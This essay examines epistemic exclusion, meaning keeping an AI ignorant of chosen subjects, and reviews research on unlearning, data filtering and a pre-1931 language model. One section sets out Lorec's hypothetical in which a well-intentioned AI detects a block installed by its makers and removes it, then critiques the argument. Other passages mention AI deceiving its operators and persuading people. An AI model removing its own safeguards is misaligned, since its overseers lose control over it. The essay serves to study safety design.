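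Buyers stay away from used cars because the dealer knows which ones are bad, and one remedy would be to make dealers as ignorant as their customers. Ignorance could also protect an AI, since one that could not model a distant blackmailer would be a poor target for blackmail.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception that needs no second player. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance shows its position only to within one step on either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of those three are even. Someone betting on whether the number was odd or even would therefore favor the wrong answer every time, and could know this before looking. The example depends on a disputed account of what someone learns from a glance, but if that account is right, an AI could sensibly avoid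 a subject that it expected to misjudge. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for some agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those that give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

### An argument that the AI would remove the block

A LessWrong user called Lorec made a more specific case against epistemic exclusion on 15 September 2024, in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*. The post concerns a superintelligence built for one limited task, with a block that is meant to stop it from thinking about distant superintelligences. Lorec argues that even an AI with good intentions would take the block out:

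1. The builders succeed in giving the AI the right basic preferences. It wants to complete its task and leave humanity unharmed.
2. They did not design every important part of its mind by hand. Once it becomes a little smarter than they are, they can't control the details of what it thinks about.
3. The AI can read human fiction. It comes across Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers pursue an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth.
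4. It realizes that it can't be sure who is giving it instructions. People trust in one another's humanity partly because they are the same kind of creature, but the AI is a different kind and has to check.
5. While checking, it notices that its thoughts stop whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its own values. It correctly judges that its makers seem to have put a block there to protect it.
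6. It also sees that an alien superintelligence that had already taken control of it, and was now posing as humanity, would find such a block very convenient.
7. Because it cares about the real humans, it feels obliged to rule this out. It removes the block.

From then on the AI designs its own defenses against hostile minds, and the builders' work on the exclusion is wasted. Lorec would rather make sure from the start that the AI's own defenses are sound, so that it never needs to undo anything.

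Lorec admits to having "no idea how to do this", offers only one scenario, and accepts that there are obvious and valid objections to generalizing from it. The post's central claim is that early superintelligences will inevitably have to deal with uncertainty about where they are and who made them. Lorec says this claim is clear in their own head, but jokes that those may be famous last words.

The weak point is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. To suspect that aliens installed the block, the AI must think about what alien superintelligences might want from it, which the block is meant to prevent. If it can follow that line of thought, the exclusion has already failed. The scenario also begins with an AI that wants to think about the subject and finds that it can't. A reflectively stable AI, as Yudkowsky defines it, would not want to think about it. Lorec's argument therefore works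 much better against a barrier imposed against the AI's wishes than against an exclusion the AI endorses, though nobody knows how to build the second kind.

Removing the block also might not serve the AI's own aims. If aliens already control what it sees and believes, thinking harder about them may not help it find the real humans. If they don't, removing the block exposes it to the danger its makers worried about. The AI could instead stop work and report its suspicion, but that might not reassure it if it doubts that its operators are human.

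A partial exclusion is more vulnerable. If designers allow passing thoughts about aliens and block only detailed models, the AI could form the suspicion in the sixth step without breaking any rule, and it would have to decide what to do about it.

### How much exclusion is enough?

Yudkowsky ended his page with a partial answer to the problem of leakage. Designers would normally have a practical reason to exclude a subject, and that reason would determine how much exclusion was enough. They might not need an AI that is as accurate as possible about everything else and has no accuracy about the excluded subject. The examples of the basement and the number 333 are so difficult because they require both.

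How much leakage the designers could accept depends on what they are afraid of. If they fear mindcrime, they might accept fairly accurate models of crowds, because an AI can predict how many people will board a train without simulating a passenger in enough detail to suffer. Manipulation is a harder case, because even a crude idea of what persuades people could be useful to an AI that wanted to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky gave no threshold for acceptable leakage in either case.

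Whatever level the designers choose also has to hold as the AI learns more. Flipping the power bill 30 percent of the time limited the AI to 66 percent accuracy about the pump when the bill was its only clue. If it had five such clues, each flipped separately at the same rate, and went with the majority, it would be right 78 percent of the time. With nine clues, it would be right 84 percent of the time. To keep its accuracy at 66 percent, the designers would have to limit what the AI could learn from all its clues together, including any they hadn't thought of.

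## How well can knowledge be kept out of today's AI models?

No published experiment appears to test Yudkowsky's proposal. The nearest evidence comes from language models, which learn by predicting vast amounts of text. Developers can try data filtering, which means removing text on a subject before they train a model, or unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove some of its knowledge. Neither method gives the model a goal of staying ignorant, but experiments with them show how easily the excluded knowledge comes back and how much other knowledge is lost with it.

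### Working out what nobody wrote down

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a fact from indirect evidence spread across many documents. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements about how far "City 50337" was from various known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, the distances contained some random error, and no document gave the city's real name. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It wasn't always right, but it did much better than guessing, without writing out any reasoning.

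The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 such statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed at the task. Like the pump in the basement, the city's identity was a compact explanation for many separate clues.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. The models also had unusual help, because they saw about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, all using the same label. Ordinary text would contain fewer traces of a deleted fact, and those traces would have no label.

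Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to choose risky options and could then report that they were risk-takers. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they meet later. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from the harmless data that a filter lets through.

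### Unlearning a single fact

Even if an unlearning method removes a fact from a model, the model may keep other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They taught these facts to four models, then used four common methods to make each model unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

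Suppose the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross has been removed from a model. The model may still contain the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. The removed fact follows from these two under the test's 48 kinship rules, which ignore stepchildren here.

Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if the rules can't derive it from what remains. They call a set of facts minimal if removing the whole set achieves this but removing only part of it does not. This is close to contraction in the theory of belief revision. There can be several minimal sets for the same target. If U is the set of facts that a method actually removed, its recall is:

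recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Here U* ranges over the minimal sets, so recall is measured on the one the method came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept. A perfect method would score 1 on both. If that set has five members and the method removes only four, recall is 0.8, but the target still follows from the remaining facts.

On average, no method reached 0.8 on both measures in any of the four models. The best result came from a simple method that runs training in reverse on the target fact. In a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), its recall averaged 0.75 when accuracy was at least 0.8. The same method could remove the target alone with little other damage, but deep unlearning of one fact could remove more than ten facts. The damage was mainly to related knowledge. In the two largest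 models, reaching a recall of 0.8 left accuracy at about 0.6 for family relationships and above 0.8 for biographical facts.

This test is strict in that it counts the target as recoverable whenever the rules imply it, even if the model would never draw the conclusion. It therefore measures what a model's remaining facts commit it to, in Levi's sense, rather than what the model has worked out.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge that seems gone when someone asks one way may be recoverable through related facts or several steps of inference. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats the task as tracing a fact back to its supporting premises and choosing which to remove. Success is also hard to measure. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that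 some tests teach the model new information while checking what it has forgotten, so unlearning may look worse than it is; other flaws can make it look better.

### Filtering before training

Filtering has done better, at least when the subject is fairly self-contained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They found these documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a second program checked some of the flagged documents. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 percent of all documents. On questions about biological threats that did not display the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of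 the computing power used for training. The models' ignorance was more than ten times as resistant to later retraining as safeguards added to a finished model.

Removing whole documents can discard useful text, because an article about hydroponic farming may contain only one sentence about food poisoning. It can also leave traces of a subject in the remaining documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

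The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one produced the false statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Performance in biology fell slightly, while scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

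In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and reserved a little of its network for biology, the knowledge they wanted to remove. Text labeled as biology could change only the reserved part, which they erased after training by setting it to zero. For any given level of general knowledge, this removed more biology than filtering did. It used about 5 or 6 percent more computing power.

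The method also worked well with unlabeled text. In a separate test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the part of the network reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. The unlabeled Spanish text had mostly changed the part that was deleted. However, the model still learns the subject during training and loses it only at the end. That may be fine for keeping knowledge away from users, but it wouldn't help against mindcrime, where the modeling itself does the harm.

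Leaving out biology articles also made the Wikipedia model somewhat worse at the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A stricter filter that removed articles on those subjects as well kept out more biology knowledge, but made the model even worse at them.

It is uncertain how these results carry over to the leading models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but warned that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. *DETER* (2026) adds training that suppresses medical knowledge, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Retraining its largest model to recover that knowledge took about twenty times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone, though the amount was still small.

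### Leaving out a century

A more ambitious kind of filtering removes everything people learned after a certain date. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained only on English text from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin with the same design on recent web pages. According to their own post, *Introducing talkie*, Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 closes about half the gap. The two perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, so a model can lack nearly a century of knowledge and still have many general skills.

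Knowledge from after a model's cutoff date is hard to keep out completely. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, mentions another developer who collected texts from before 1424 and later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19 percent of them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's builders avoided the newest AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert modern facts into old text. Telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

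These are all cases of contamination, but a model might also infer knowledge that was left out of its training data. Talkie's builders ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, a question they credit to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* treats this as unanswered. If a model could do it, removing every document that mentioned the theory would not be enough to keep the theory out.

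### When a document supplies the answer

A filtered model can use the missing knowledge as soon as someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method. In a harmless example, Talkie, whose training text predates electronic computers, could write very short programs in the programming language Python after seeing a few samples.

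Filtering therefore protects a model that works alone much better than one that can search the web. Filtering also lacks the main feature of an epistemic exclusion, which is that an AI could have the evidence and still not draw the conclusion. A technique called circuit breaking comes somewhat closer by training a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject disrupts its internal processing. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models with this extra training largely failed to use the answer even when it was in the passage. But the effect was less durable than filtering under further training, and no combination of defenses withstood every attack.

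A filtered model can also still roughly recognize the subject it is missing. Rathi and Radford could tell medical text from other text using their filtered models' internal activity almost as well as they could using an unfiltered model's. The filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, and Rathi and Radford suspect that these models had learned to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. After training to decline medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more questions on other subjects. This is mildly encouraging for the behaviorist genie, whose designers need some way to detect a forbidden subject, because it suggests that a model can recognize a medical question without knowing much medicine.

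### A subject with no edges

Researchers run these experiments on subjects with fairly clear boundaries. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.

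An understanding of people is a very broad domain of knowledge, and almost every text reveals something about what its writer wanted, believed or expected a reader to know. A model trained without psychology textbooks or novels could still learn about people from restaurant reviews.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes nearest to excluding a subject in order to change an AI's behavior. It compares models trained with and without text about AI, because a model might imitate the badly behaved machines it reads about. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned behavior, but adding invented examples of well-behaved AI worked far better. On one set of test questions, the added examples cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40 percent to 6 percent. If that result holds more widely, developers may improve behavior more by teaching a subject well than by leaving it out.

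### STEM AI

One proposal is to choose training material that contains very little about people, so that developers don't have to filter them out. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls this STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger, then at MIRI, drew on Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models. He hoped that such an AI would be much less able to trick people, and that modeling no agents would make it less likely to become an agent with its own goals.

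Hubinger also warned that a model that considers only its permitted subjects might, while solving a problem, create another model that considers forbidden ones. He suggested that developers could either try to prevent the system from developing any internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or allow only processes that ignore the later consequences of their output. It was unclear whether either would work.

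STEM AI also could not help align other AIs with people, because its own safety would depend on never thinking about people. It might therefore produce technology that made powerful AI easier to build but no safer. Hubinger considered having it work on something that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. He doubted that this would solve the problem, and such work seems to conflict with keeping the system ignorant of human minds.

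He was right that science would be a valuable use of AI, and he gave protein research as an example. But OpenAI, for one, has pursued scientific uses with models that learned from human writing. In December 2025 Axios reported on the company's use of a general-purpose model in laboratory biology, in *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*. Even GPT-4b micro, OpenAI's specialized protein model, was not a STEM AI in Hubinger's sense. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research*, the company started from a smaller version of GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, to make use of its existing knowledge. This fits Shah's expectation that AI would learn to reason more easily from people than from scratch.

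Meanwhile, general models have become very good at persuading people, which a behaviorist genie is meant to be bad at. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested an AI against 56 top competitive debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a leading international tournament. The debaters helped choose the policy questions and prepared for an average of eight paid hours. Their conversations shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the AI's shifted them by 4.6 points more.

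This doesn't prove that the AI had a detailed model of each listener. Earlier research found that conversations that contain many facts are especially good at changing views on policy, and an AI can produce relevant facts faster than any debater. So an AI that knew a lot about taxes but little about people might still win some of these arguments.
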